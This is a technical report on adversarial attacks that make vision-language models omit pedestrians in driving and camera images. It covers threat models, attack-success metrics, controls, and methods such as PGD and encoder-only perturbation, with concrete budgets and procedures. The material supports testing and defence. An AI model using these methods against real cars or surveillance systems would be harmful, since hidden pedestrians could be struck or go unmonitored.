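# Adversarial attacks that make vision-language models miss people in driving and surveillance images

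## How a vision-language model reports the people in an image

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and a written question or instruction, and answers in text or, in some driving systems, with a planned path for the car. Researchers are trying VLMs in automated driving and in the analysis of camera footage, where a basic task is to report whether a person is present. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the model's input that makes its answer wrong. The attacks covered here make the model leave out a person whom a human would notice in the same image.

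In a sample output from *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026), a VLM correctly reports the people at an urban junction, although a black block covers part of the image. Its description mentions pedestrians and cyclists on a marked crosswalk, its checklist includes the entry "pedestrian: true", and its driving decision is NO because people are crossing. In a hypothetical attack on this image, someone alters the pixels so faintly that the picture looks the same on a screen, but the same model, given the same question, describes a clear road and approves moving off. Researchers have produced similar results. In NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, slightly altering a photograph of a red traffic light changed a VLM's answer from "stop" to "go". In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026)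 changed each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255, and in 38% of images the model then named a different object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the real one was.

### From pixels to words

Most open VLMs share the same layout. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a chain of three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model.

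The software first resizes the image to a size the encoder accepts. The encoder cuts it into small squares and turns each square into a vector, a long list of numbers. Over many layers, the encoder combines information from different vectors, so the vector for a square on a pedestrian's coat also contains information about the kerb and the car behind, and a change elsewhere in the picture can alter it. The projector, usually a small network of two layers, then converts the vectors into visual tokens, which have the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the visual tokens in one sequence with the tokens of the question and generates its answer one token at a time, computing a score for every possible next token at each step.

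Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, write the chain down formally. With *I* for the image, *P* for the prompt, *v* for the encoder, *M* for the projector and *f* for the language model, and with the step that encodes the prompt left out, it comes to

answer = *f*( *M*( *v*(*I*) ), *P* ).

The image enters only through *v*. In the four models that Zini and colleagues compared, the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of all parameters, so a relatively small component determines what information about the image reaches the larger language model.

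Errors at different points in this chain can make a model miss a person. Theodoridis and colleagues rendered pairs of simulated street scenes, identical except that one contained a pedestrian, and trained simple linear classifiers ("probes") to tell the pairs apart from the model's internal activations. The probes easily detected the pedestrian from the middle layers of the encoder through to the end of the language model, though less easily as the distance grew. In some of their tests, which also covered counting, position and orientation, the probe succeeded but the model still answered wrongly. They call this a cognitive failure, in which the information is present but the model does not connect it properly with language. In a perceptual failure, the probe doesn't find the information either. A linear probe can miss information that is stored nonlinearly, so its failure is weaker evidence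 than its success. Both failures have the same effect on a car, but the difference matters when repairing the model, because retraining the encoder will do little if the information already reaches the language model intact.

### How few tokens a pedestrian gets

LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, takes images of 336×336 pixels. It divides each image into a 24×24 grid of squares, each 14 pixels wide, which gives 576 visual tokens.

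Resizing a 1920×1080-pixel camera frame to that format shrinks widths to 17.5% and heights to 31% of the original. A pedestrian who measured 60×160 pixels then measures about 10×50, less than one square wide and about three and a half squares tall. Depending on where the grid lines fall, the pedestrian appears in four to ten of the 576 tokens, although the bounding box has the area of fewer than three. Each of those tokens also contains road or wall. If the software instead keeps the frame's proportions and pads the rest with blank bands, the pedestrian shrinks to about 10×28 pixels and appears in at most six tokens.

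The simulated camera in the probing study has a 90-degree field of view and produces images 1920 pixels wide, so a person *H* metres tall at a distance of *D* metres appears 960 × *H*/*D* pixels high. A 1.75-metre adult who appears 160 pixels high is therefore only about 10 metres away. At 30 metres, the same adult is 56 pixels high and perhaps 21 wide, and covers a third of a single token after the image is squeezed.

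Newer models lose less detail. Qwen2-VL, which Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Qwen2-VL*, accepts images at varying resolutions and produces more tokens for larger ones. Its successors do the same, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), and they merge each block of four neighbouring squares into one token to reduce the number of tokens. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the token count as height times width divided by 14×14×4 for Qwen2.5-VL, and by 16×16×4 for Qwen3-VL. Ignoring rounding at the edges, these formulas give the following token counts for the two pedestrians above.

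| Input handling | Tokens for the whole frame | Pedestrian at about 10 m | Pedestrian at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezed to 336×336, squares of 14 pixels | 576 | 2.7 tokens' area | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, full resolution | about 2,645 | 12.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, full resolution | about 2,025 | 9.4 | 1.1 |

Qwen3-VL, the newest of the three, uses fewer tokens for the frame than its predecessor. It compensates in part with features from intermediate layers of the encoder, which, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), also go directly into the first layers of the language model. These features may preserve fine detail that the encoder's last layer has blurred.

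Other models cut a large image into tiles, encode each tile at full size and add a shrunken copy of the whole image for context. Liu and colleagues tried this in a high-resolution version of LLaVA-1.5, and InternVL3.5 works the same way. Models with flexible resolution still shrink images above a maximum size. Anyone testing a system should therefore record the size at which the image reaches the encoder, because the camera's specification alone doesn't determine it.

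More tokens make a small figure easier to report, but they don't protect against manipulation. Zini and colleagues' attacks also worked on Qwen2.5-VL.

### What a detector provides and a VLM does not

Camera systems have long used object detectors to find people. A detector returns boxes, each with a class from a fixed list ("person", "car", "bicycle") and a confidence score. The operator sets a threshold, say 0.5. If a pedestrian's box scores 0.4, the system leaves it out of the output, but an engineer can still log the score or lower the threshold.

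A VLM that describes a scene in prose computes scores for possible next words, given the words before them. Unlike the scores in a detector's list, none of these belongs to a particular person at a particular place. If the description mentions a parked van and the weather but omits a child, no low score indicates the omission. The omission also doesn't prove that the information was missing inside the model, since captions leave out many things. A direct question, such as "Is there a pedestrian ahead?", limits the answer to whether a pedestrian is present, and someone with access to the scores for "yes" and "no" can then recover something like a detector's confidence.

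Some VLMs can also give locations on request. Qwen3-VL, for example, can return boxes or points with coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000. The output resembles a detector's, but the model generates the coordinates as text, just as it generates a description, and it can leave a person out of the list of boxes as well as the description.

The same freedom also leads to the opposite error, reporting a person who isn't there. Liu and colleagues note that the original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions because its training data contained few short answers. On POPE, a benchmark that tests whether models report objects that aren't in the picture, that model had F1 scores between 70 and 76, while the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored between 84 and 87. F1 penalises both false reports and omissions. A model that always answered "yes" would never miss a pedestrian, so a test containing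 only scenes with people can't distinguish it from an accurate one.

Vision-language models often miss people even in images no attacker has altered. In *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception*, Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues (2025) asked nine models of under 4 billion parameters simple questions about traffic scenes, covering the presence, number and walking direction of pedestrians and the state of lights and signs. The best small model averaged about 60% correct and human participants about 85%, though only 23 people took part. The models missed pedestrians within 20 metres and at times reported people in empty scenes. An attack result is therefore hard to interpret without the same model's results on the unaltered images.

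### Why an invisible change can matter

The underlying weakness is older than VLMs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied image classifiers, networks that assign one label from a fixed set. For an image *x* and a wrong label *l* of their choice, they looked for the smallest change *r* that made the classifier label *x* + *r* as *l*. They found such a change for every image they tried. In their best-known examples, the classifier AlexNet labelled a series of ordinary photographs "ostrich" after changes averaging 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In a second set, closer to the subject of this report, a car recogniser correctly identified photographs of cars but no longer identified them as cars after a hardly perceptible change.

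They named such inputs adversarial examples. The change is called the adversarial perturbation, and it differs from ordinary noise much more in its direction than in its size. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

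Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this mainly to networks processing their input in a linear way. A linear unit multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel changes by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, every change increases the sum, which rises by ε times the total of the weights' absolute values. Random changes mostly cancel out. A colour image of 336×336 pixels has 338,688 values, so with weights of equal size, the coordinated change shifts the sum about 580 times (the square root of 338,688) as far as a typical random change of the same strength. Real networks are only partly linear, so this calculation explains why tiny changes can have large effects but doesn't predict how large they will be in a given model.

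A language model's general knowledge of streets does not reliably protect a VLM from these errors. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) summarises early work that applied the classifier attacks to VLMs and found that small perturbations degraded both captions and answers to questions. In NVIDIA's traffic-light example, the model outputs whichever word scores highest. Early in the attack, "stop" led "go" by 13.1 to 11.8, but after twenty small adjustments to the image, "go" led by 13.7 to 5.6. With a different target, the same procedure made the model answer "eject", which the designers of a stop-or-go system probably would not have planned for.

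The language model can make an attack harder for a human supervisor to notice, because it can give a coherent answer where a garbled one would have been a warning. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar observed that when an altered image carried contradictory signals, the language model combined them into one coherent account.

### Where these models are in use

In their probing study, Theodoridis and colleagues describe two main roles for VLMs in driving research. In the first, the VLM makes a high-level decision, such as slowing down or yielding, and a specialised driving module turns it into a path. In the second, the VLM drives end to end, producing the path or control signals itself, either as text or through an added component that outputs numbers. If the VLM misses a pedestrian, a separate driving module may still have its own information about them, but an end-to-end system may have nothing to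 contradict the error.

*Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents an early attack on vision-language models for driving and lists examples of these models. LingoQA and Dolphins answer questions about traffic scenes. LMDrive controls a simulated car in a closed loop, where each action changes the next image. DriveLM combines answering questions with planning.

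A vision-language model that runs on a car's own computer has to be small enough to fit in its memory. Theodoridis and colleagues calculate that InternVL3-78B would need about 156 GB for its parameters alone, but the largest version of NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, a common vehicle computer, has 64 GB of memory in total. Attack results on models with a few billion parameters are therefore more relevant to cars than they might seem, given how much larger the big commercial models are.

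*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026), a study with authors from Mercedes-Benz and the Technical University of Munich, describes VLMs as "increasingly being explored" for driving. The researchers included NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 among the five models they tested because of its production-oriented design, but that design doesn't establish that the model is used in customers' cars. On clean images from one driving benchmark, Alpamayo-1.5 answered 50% of the questions correctly, the best result of the five. The attack by Zhang, Wang and colleagues also ran on research models, in a simulator and on physical test vehicles.

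There is less public information about camera analysis. *VESSI* (2026) is a research paper on VLM support for surveillance and investigations, and NVIDIA mentions processing camera feeds among the things developers can build with VLMs, which is evidence of capability but not of how many systems are installed. A published attack result applies to one particular combination of model, image resolution and accompanying question, so a buyer would have to ask the vendor which combination the product uses.

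## Fixing the attacker's access and the definition of a missed person

Two testers can attack the same model, with the same image size and the same question, and report very different results because they gave the attacker different access or defined success differently. One tester may give the attacker the model's weights, while another provides only a printer. They may also count any changed description as a success, or only descriptions that leave out a pedestrian. A test plan has to define the attacker's access and what counts as a missed person before anyone alters an image.

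### What the attacker can reach and know

Attackers can manipulate a VLM's input in four ways. An attacker with access to the digital feed can change pixel values after the camera captures the image. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) mentions a version in which the attacker intercepts the camera data before the operating system processes it. An attacker without such access can place an object in the scene, such as an adversarial patch, a visible pattern that a computer has optimised to mislead a model. A typographic attack uses readable words in the scene, whose meaning can mislead a model that reads. Finally, some systems supply text along with the image, such as a caption or an incident report, and that text may be false.

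The attacker's knowledge varies independently of the route. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the answer. A grey-box attacker knows only part of the model, usually the vision encoder. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. The entries below are judgements about how realistic each pairing of route and knowledge is, not measured frequencies.

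| Route | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital feed | Realistic for an insider, or for an intruder where the product runs an open model; otherwise a worst-case test | Plausible where the product uses a public encoder and the attacker can alter stored or transmitted footage | Plausible with the same access to footage, but takes many queries or a stand-in model |
| Objects in the scene | Rare outside the laboratory; indicates how harmful a printed pattern could become | Plausible, since the attacker can optimise the pattern on a public encoder | The usual position of a stranger at the roadside; distance, light and angle weaken the effect |
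| Words in the scene | Realistic, but inside knowledge adds little | Realistic, but inside knowledge adds little | Highly realistic, since anyone can put up a sign |
| Text supplied with the image | Realistic for an insider who knows the full prompt | Plausible where documentation reveals which text the system passes on | Realistic where outsiders can write text that reaches the prompt; impossible where the operator fixes all of it |

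*When Alignment Fails* (2025), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, uses white-box access only to find the worst case and calls black-box access the most realistic threat to deployed systems. Grey-box access is also realistic, because developers reuse public encoders. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) compared three driving models in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. One of them, Dolphins, uses the encoder from CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions, and another, OmniDrive, uses a related public encoder.

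The label "black-box" covers two kinds of attacker with very different access to the target model. In the same study, each patch took about 6,000 queries to optimise. A company's own test team can send its model 6,000 images, but a stranger cannot send any to the computer in a passing car. The stranger has to develop the attack on a surrogate, a model open to inspection, and hope that it transfers, meaning it also works on the car's model. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) took this approach in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, using surrogates to compute their changes to driving videos. Both studies call their setting black-box, so a test record should also give the number of queries to the target.

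An attacker's control over the image matters as much as their knowledge of the model. NVIDIA points out that real attackers can often alter only part of the view, though they may then have less need to hide the change. NVIDIA's simple patches would have needed pixel-perfect placement to work as stickers. Tests that paste a pattern into a stored photograph can therefore greatly overstate the threat from a printed one. As of September 2025, most attacks on driving VLMs were digital, according to *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

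If the system has a defence, the plan must also say whether the attacker knows about it, which would make the attack adaptive.

### Omitted, ignored or lost in a scrambled scene

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing ten metres ahead of the car. Under attack, the model might describe a clear road and recommend driving on, mention the pedestrian but still recommend keeping speed, or describe a different scene altogether, with the pedestrian missing along with everything else. Researchers often count all three as successful attacks, but they need different fixes. A rule that brakes whenever the description contains a person would help when the model reports the pedestrian but recommends keeping speed, but not when it omits the pedestrian. A completely wrong description may be easier to catch than either of the other failures, since it conflicts with the previous frames and with other sensors.

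Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, recorded actions and descriptions separately. In their simulated crosswalk, the driving model LeapVAD recommended the unsafe action in 68.4% of attacked frames, yet its descriptions contained a pedestrian-related word in 48.2%. These add up to 116.6%, so if both percentages cover the same frames, at least 16.6% of the frames had both an unsafe recommendation and a pedestrian-related word. A reader who saw only the 68.4% could mistake it for the share of frames in which the model missed the pedestrian.

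Bin Jahlan and colleagues compared the words of each description before and after the attack and counted a success when the overlap fell below 0.5. The overlap is the number of distinct words found in both texts divided by the number found in either. By this measure, their attack succeeded on 84.2% of dashcam videos with Qwen2.5-VL. In one printed example from another model, with an overlap of 0.27, the car moves forward and then stops in the original description, but only drives forward in the one produced after the attack. That error may be serious, but it concerns the car's own movement and not a person.

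Word overlap can misjudge an attack in both directions. "A pedestrian crosses the road ahead" and "A person is walking across the street in front" report the same thing but share only two of thirteen different words, an overlap of 0.15. In the sentence "A car drives along a sunny street past parked cars and a cyclist while a pedestrian crosses ahead", deleting everything from "while" onwards removes the pedestrian but leaves an overlap of 11/15, or 0.73, so the attack would count as a failure.

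It is safer to record, for every attacked frame, whether the description reports the person, whether the recommended action is safe, and whether the rest of the description still fits the scene. The last check also helps distinguish an attack that conceals one person from one that makes the whole description inaccurate, though specialized concealment metrics measure this difference more finely.

### Counting the misses

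A missed person is someone who appears in the model's output for the clean image but not in its output for the version the attacker altered. The person must still be visible to a human looking at the altered image, so a pedestrian physically covered by a poster does not count.

The detection rate is the share of frames containing a person in which the model reports that person. The detection drop is the clean rate minus the rate under attack, in percentage points. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the attack reaches its stated goal. For omissions, the fairest version is the conditional ASR, which counts only frames in which the model reports the person when the image is clean. It is the share of those frames in which the model misses the person under attack.

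For example, a test set might contain 200 frames with a pedestrian in each. The model reports the pedestrian in 184 frames before the attack and in 42 after it, and all 42 are among the 184.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean detection rate | 184 / 200 | 92% |
| Detection rate under attack | 42 / 200 | 21% |
| Detection drop | 92 − 21 | 71 points |
| Conditional ASR | (184 − 42) / 184 | 77% |
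| All omissions under attack | (200 − 42) / 200 | 79% |

The 79% includes 16 frames in which the model missed the pedestrian even before the attack. An attack can also make a model report someone it had overlooked. If six of the 42 frames were among those 16, only 36 of the original 184 detections would remain. The drop would still be 71 points, but the conditional ASR would rise to 148/184, or 80%. A tester therefore needs the result for each frame, not just the two totals.

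The drop and the conditional ASR can also rank models differently. If a weak model falls from 50% to 5%, its drop is 45 points and its conditional ASR is at least 90%. A stronger model that falls from 95% to 40% has a larger drop, 55 points, but its conditional ASR can be as low as 58%, and it still reports eight times as many pedestrians under attack as the weak model. Each model's conditional ASR covers a different set of frames, and a weak model's set probably contains the easy ones. A comparison between models should therefore also give the ASR on the frames that all of them got right without the attack.

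Repeated attempts can inflate an ASR. If each of ten independent attempts has a 20% chance of success, at least one succeeds 89% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which covers attempts to make chatbots break their rules, recommends stating whether a percentage counts single answers or requests with at least one success among several tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) likewise treats this choice as part of what an ASR means. The same applies to frames, since missing the pedestrian in at least one frame of the approach is a much weaker finding than missing them in most frames.

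For video, persistence measures how long an attack works without interruption, which a frame average leaves out. Fernandez and colleagues define it as the longest unbroken run of successful attack frames in each trial, averaged over the trials. Suppose a model misses the pedestrian in five of ten frames. The longest run is one frame if the misses alternate with correct reports, and five if they are consecutive. In Fernandez and colleagues' crosswalk scenario, where frames are half a second apart and the car moves at 30 km/h, the run of five spans two seconds, in which the car travels about 17 metres. A filter that accepts a changed report only after three matching frames in a row would stop the alternating misses but not the run of five.

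The transfer rate measures how well an attack carries over to another model. In their transfer study, Fernandez and colleagues calculate it by dividing the ASR on the new model by the ASR on the model for which they made the patch. A patch that scores 60% on its own model and 54% on a second model has a transfer rate of 0.9. A patch that scores 90% and 63% has a transfer rate of only 0.7, although it succeeds more often on the second model. Studies should therefore always report the ASR on the second model alongside the transfer rate.

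### How scoring goes wrong

Searching the answer for words such as "pedestrian" is quick and repeatable but often wrong. It counts "no pedestrians are visible" as a detection, which hides the failure the attacker wants. Fernandez and colleagues searched for "pedestrian", "person", "walker" and "crossing", so "the car approaches a crossing" counts as a detection but "two men step off the kerb" does not. The 16.6% calculated above for LeapVAD may therefore include frames in which no description mentioned an actual pedestrian.

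Negation is only one way to mention people without reporting that they are present. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, collected 25,497 object mentions from the captions of five VLMs and identified those that do not assert the object's presence. Besides negated mentions, they found hedged ones ("there may be"), depictive ones (a picture of the object) and mentions of purpose, as in "a bench for people to sit on". On random photographs, these non-asserting mentions made up 4.2% to 5.0% of all mentions for the four newer models and 1.3% for LLaVA-1.5. An attack that makes a model deny seeing people could raise the share well above that. Depictive mentions are a particular problem in tests with roadside posters, because a keyword search can count a woman in an advertisement as a woman on the road.

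A language model can read the answer instead, and it handles plain negation well. Hsu and colleagues tested THRONE, a metric in which a language model judges whether a caption implies that an object exists. It misjudged no more than 2% of negated mentions for four of the five captioning models and 14% for the fifth. But it counted 55% to 66% of hedged and depictive mentions as claims that the object was present. People find hedges difficult too. The study's two annotators matched the automatic labels for 98.9% of negated mentions but only 82.6% of hedged ones. A tester should decide beforehand whether "possibly a person near the bus" counts as reporting a person, or put such answers in a separate category.

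Direct yes/no questions avoid most of this wording trouble, but other models besides the original LLaVA also lean towards "yes". *VaPR* (2025) found this in versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, even where "no" was correct. Training can change the lean. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026), LLaVA-1.5-7B at first answered "yes" to 43% of a balanced set of POPE questions, compared with about 50% for an unbiased model. One method of further training raised this to 86% and cut accuracy from 82% to 61%. Further training on the answers alone still raised the share of "yes" answers to 59%.

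Testing the model on matching frames without people can reveal a bias towards answering "yes". A model that answers "yes" to 90% of the frames with a pedestrian and 80% of the empty ones barely distinguishes between them, despite its 90% detection rate. The empty frames also help to identify an attack that only seems to hide the pedestrian because it pushes the model towards "no" on every question.

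Model judges make their own errors when they grade longer answers. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's robustness depended heavily on its prompt template and the choice of judge model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that many judges of text attacks on chatbots came close to random guessing once the attacks had distorted the output. Judging image descriptions is a different task, but a judge that works on clean descriptions may also fail on attacked ones. People should label a sample of both kinds without knowing which is which, and the tester should publish the judge's error rate for each.

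The last error is treating frames from the same approach as independent. Images taken half a second apart show the same pedestrian, street and light, so 200 frames from 20 approaches contain less information than 200 separate scenes. A standard approximation divides the number of frames by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of frames per approach and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With ten frames per approach and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 frames contain about as much information as 36 independent ones. The margin of error around the 21% in the worked example then grows from about 6 percentage points to about 13.

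In the transfer study, Fernandez and colleagues ran five trials per condition with 8 to 12 frames each. They used generalised estimating equations, a regression method that allows for correlation within a trial. This kind of correction is appropriate, but five trials still don't cover a broad sample of streets. A simpler option is to resample whole trials instead of single frames when calculating the uncertainty.

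### Controls that separate the attack from everything else

The minimum control is to run the model on the clean image, and to do so twice if it chooses its words partly at random. Differences between the two clean answers show how much a description changes without an attack. Bin Jahlan and colleagues queried each video once clean and once altered, so chance may explain some of the difference between the two descriptions.

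Attacks that make faint changes to the whole image should be compared with random noise of equal size. The perturbation budget (ε) is the most the attacker may change any pixel. The control moves each pixel up or down at random by ε, and the tester adds it at the same point in the processing chain as the attack. If the model also misses pedestrians under random noise, it is fragile in general, and less of the attack's success is due to the attacker's calculations. Bin Jahlan and colleagues compared their method with two established attacks, FGSM, which computes the change in one step, and PGD, which uses many small steps. FGSM succeeded in 18% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. A test with random noise would show how much of that success was possible with any disturbance of the same size.

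Tests of a printed pattern need a comparison with an ordinary poster of the same size in the same place, preferably one without people in it. In their transfer study, Fernandez and colleagues used approaches with no patch as the baseline. That measures the effect of adding a patch, but it does not separate the effect of the optimised pattern from the effect of having any bright panel there. Suppose that, in the worked example, the model still reports the pedestrian in 170 of 200 frames when an ordinary poster hangs there. Seven of the 71 points then come from having a poster and 64 from the pattern. For the same reason, tests of attacks with words need a comparison with a sign that has harmless wording.

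Researchers can check whether a model uses the picture at all by replacing it with a completely black image. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) did this with driving questions, using models that are now old. On multiple-choice questions about how other road users were moving, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with the images and 59.5% without them. Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, so it had evidently been using the pictures. On open-ended questions, which a judge model graded using a detailed marking scheme, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score without an image.

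The questions made the answers easy to guess. Many named the camera and gave the object's coordinates, which a model could use to guess the object's movement, and in the original dataset 78.6% of the answers about the car's own behaviour were "going straight". A question about pedestrians should not reveal where to look, and the test set should include enough images of empty streets that a model cannot score well by guessing.

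### Glare, fog, blur and a dirty lens

Natural corruption is the remaining control, because a model that misses as many pedestrians in fog as under attack has a problem that no attacker created. In October 2026, Mammen and colleagues measured how four kinds of camera corruption affect five recent models, three of them general (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B) and two built for driving (DriveFusionQA-4B and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5-10B). They made separate copies of each image with a bright patch of glare, uneven fog, horizontal motion blur, or two to four blurred ovals imitating a dirty lens. The motion blur spread each point over 15 to 34 pixels, which could easily make an adult 30 metres away unrecognisable, since they would be only about 21 pixels wide.

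The four question sets covered different skills. DrivingVQA is based on French driving-theory tests. NuScenes-QA-mini covers whether objects are present, how many there are and what they are doing, so it is the closest of the four to a test of whether models notice pedestrians. STRIDE-QA Bench covers distances and directions, and no model got more than 18.1% right even on clean images. Open Spatial Reasoning has only 50 questions, so each answer changes the score by two percentage points.

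On DrivingVQA, no corruption changed any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. Accuracy fell more on NuScenes-QA-mini, mostly because of glare.

| Model, on NuScenes-QA-mini | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, glare | Accuracy, fog | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 49.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 54.7 | 63.3 |
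| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 42.3% | 29.5 | 40.4 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 37.7% | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 47.4% | 19.1 | 21.9 |

Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If all of Qwen3.5-9B's calibration error came from overconfidence, its average confidence was about 92% on clean images and 93% under glare, while its accuracy fell by almost 13 points. A system that requests help only when confidence is low would then have given no warning of the drop.

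Mammen and colleagues also checked whether an uncertainty score could separate right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, glare reduced this from 64.7 to 52.1. DriveFusionQA-4B became slightly more accurate under every corruption, but its uncertainty score became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones each time. Stable accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model copes with bad images. Xie and colleagues had similarly found that 15 corruptions clearly reduced human accuracy but left most models' scores almost unchanged, probably because the models were often guessing from the text anyway.

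The researchers then tried a remedy, Visual Evidence Augmentation, which uses the model's attention to emphasise the relevant parts of the image while it answers. On NuScenes-QA-mini, it raised Alpamayo-1.5's accuracy by 3 to 8.5 points and lowered LLaVA-OneVision's by 1 to 4. On DrivingVQA, Alpamayo-1.5's accuracy also rose, but its confidence became less reliable. The extra computation usually took less than a second and at most about three seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels 25 metres.

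None of these scores is a rate of missed pedestrians, since the question sets mix people with vehicles, counts and traffic rules. A tester therefore can't subtract the 13 points that Qwen3.5-9B lost under glare from a 71-point drop in detection. But a tester can reuse the method by applying the same corruptions to the pedestrian frames of the attack test, asking the same question and scoring the answers in the same way. Human reviewers should first remove any corrupted frames in which they can no longer see the pedestrian.

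## Testing with faint noise over the whole image

Someone who can alter the camera feed or a stored image can compute a change that is hard to see and pushes the model towards a mistake, whereas fog and glare degrade an image without aiming at any particular error. Researchers often begin with this attack because it doesn't require printing anything or testing on a street, and because a white-box version gives an idea of how badly a model can fail. Most of them have measured changed descriptions or wrong answers to driving questions rather than missed pedestrians.

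### Projected gradient descent

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The tester first expresses the attacker's goal as a loss, a number that falls as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. In its traffic-light example, NVIDIA built a loss that fell as the score for "go" rose and the score for "stop" dropped. This attack is called targeted because it aims for a particular wrong output, whereas an untargeted attack aims for any wrong output.

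The software then calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows for every colour value in the image whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. PGD ignores the steepness and uses only the direction. It moves every value by the same small step α in the direction that lowers the loss, and then clips any value that has moved further from the original than the budget ε allows. With *x* for the image and *L* for the loss, one round is

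*x*(next) = clip( *x* − α · sign(∇*L*(*x*)) ).

Suppose a pixel's red value is 120 and the budget is 4 levels out of 255. If the gradient is positive, a step of one level lowers the value to 119. After four steps in the same direction it reaches 116, and the clip undoes any further decrease. The clip also keeps every value between 0 and 255. The software recalculates the gradient after each step, because in a real network the best direction changes as the image changes.

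The signed step makes sense if the limit applies to each pixel separately. Changing one pixel then doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others, so the attacker may as well change even pixels with little influence on the loss by the full amount allowed.

A simple calculation illustrates Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about linear scores. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each has a weight of 0.001, positive or negative, and the attacker moves every value by 4/255 in the direction that helps the attack, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255, or about 2.4. If the directions are random, the typical shift is only √150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255, or about 0.006. Random noise would need steps of about six times the full range from black to white to typically shift the score by 2.4. If the score were the lead of one answer over another, that shift would be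 more than enough to reverse the lead of 1.3 that "stop" had over "go" early in NVIDIA's attack.

PGD can miss a harmful change that exists within the budget, for example because the step size is badly chosen or the search runs for too few rounds. So although a successful attack proves that such a change exists, a failed one doesn't rule it out.

### Through the whole model or the encoder alone

NVIDIA calculated the gradient through the whole of PaliGemma 2, from the answer back to the pixels. This approach lets the attacker choose the words that the model should produce, but it requires a fixed question and the weights of the whole model.

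An attacker can instead target only the vision encoder. *VEAttack* (2025) describes this as a grey-box attack because the attacker needs the encoder's weights and the image, but not the language model or the question. The language model receives the encoder's output, so a sufficiently distorted encoding can affect the answer to any question about the image.

In an August 2026 study from the French defence and electronics company Thales, Zini and colleagues used this approach for both targeted and untargeted attacks. In the targeted version, the software encodes a second image, the target, and alters the first image until its encoding resembles the target's. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two sets of vectors. In the untargeted version, the software maximises the difference between the altered image's encoding and the original's. At the start the two encodings are identical,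 so the gradient is zero and the software can't use it to decide how to change the image. Zini and colleagues therefore add a tiny amount of random noise before the first step.

Attacking the encoder alone takes much less memory and time. On a graphics card with 80 GB of memory, the end-to-end attack used 44% to 47% of the memory, and the encoder-only attack used 13% to 16%, or about 10 to 13 GB. For Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder-only attack produced an altered image in about 100 seconds, while the end-to-end attack ran for more than 20 minutes without success. The encoder-only attack takes no more computation when the language model is larger. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen uses the same encoder as the small one, and the encoder makes up only 0.9% of that larger model.

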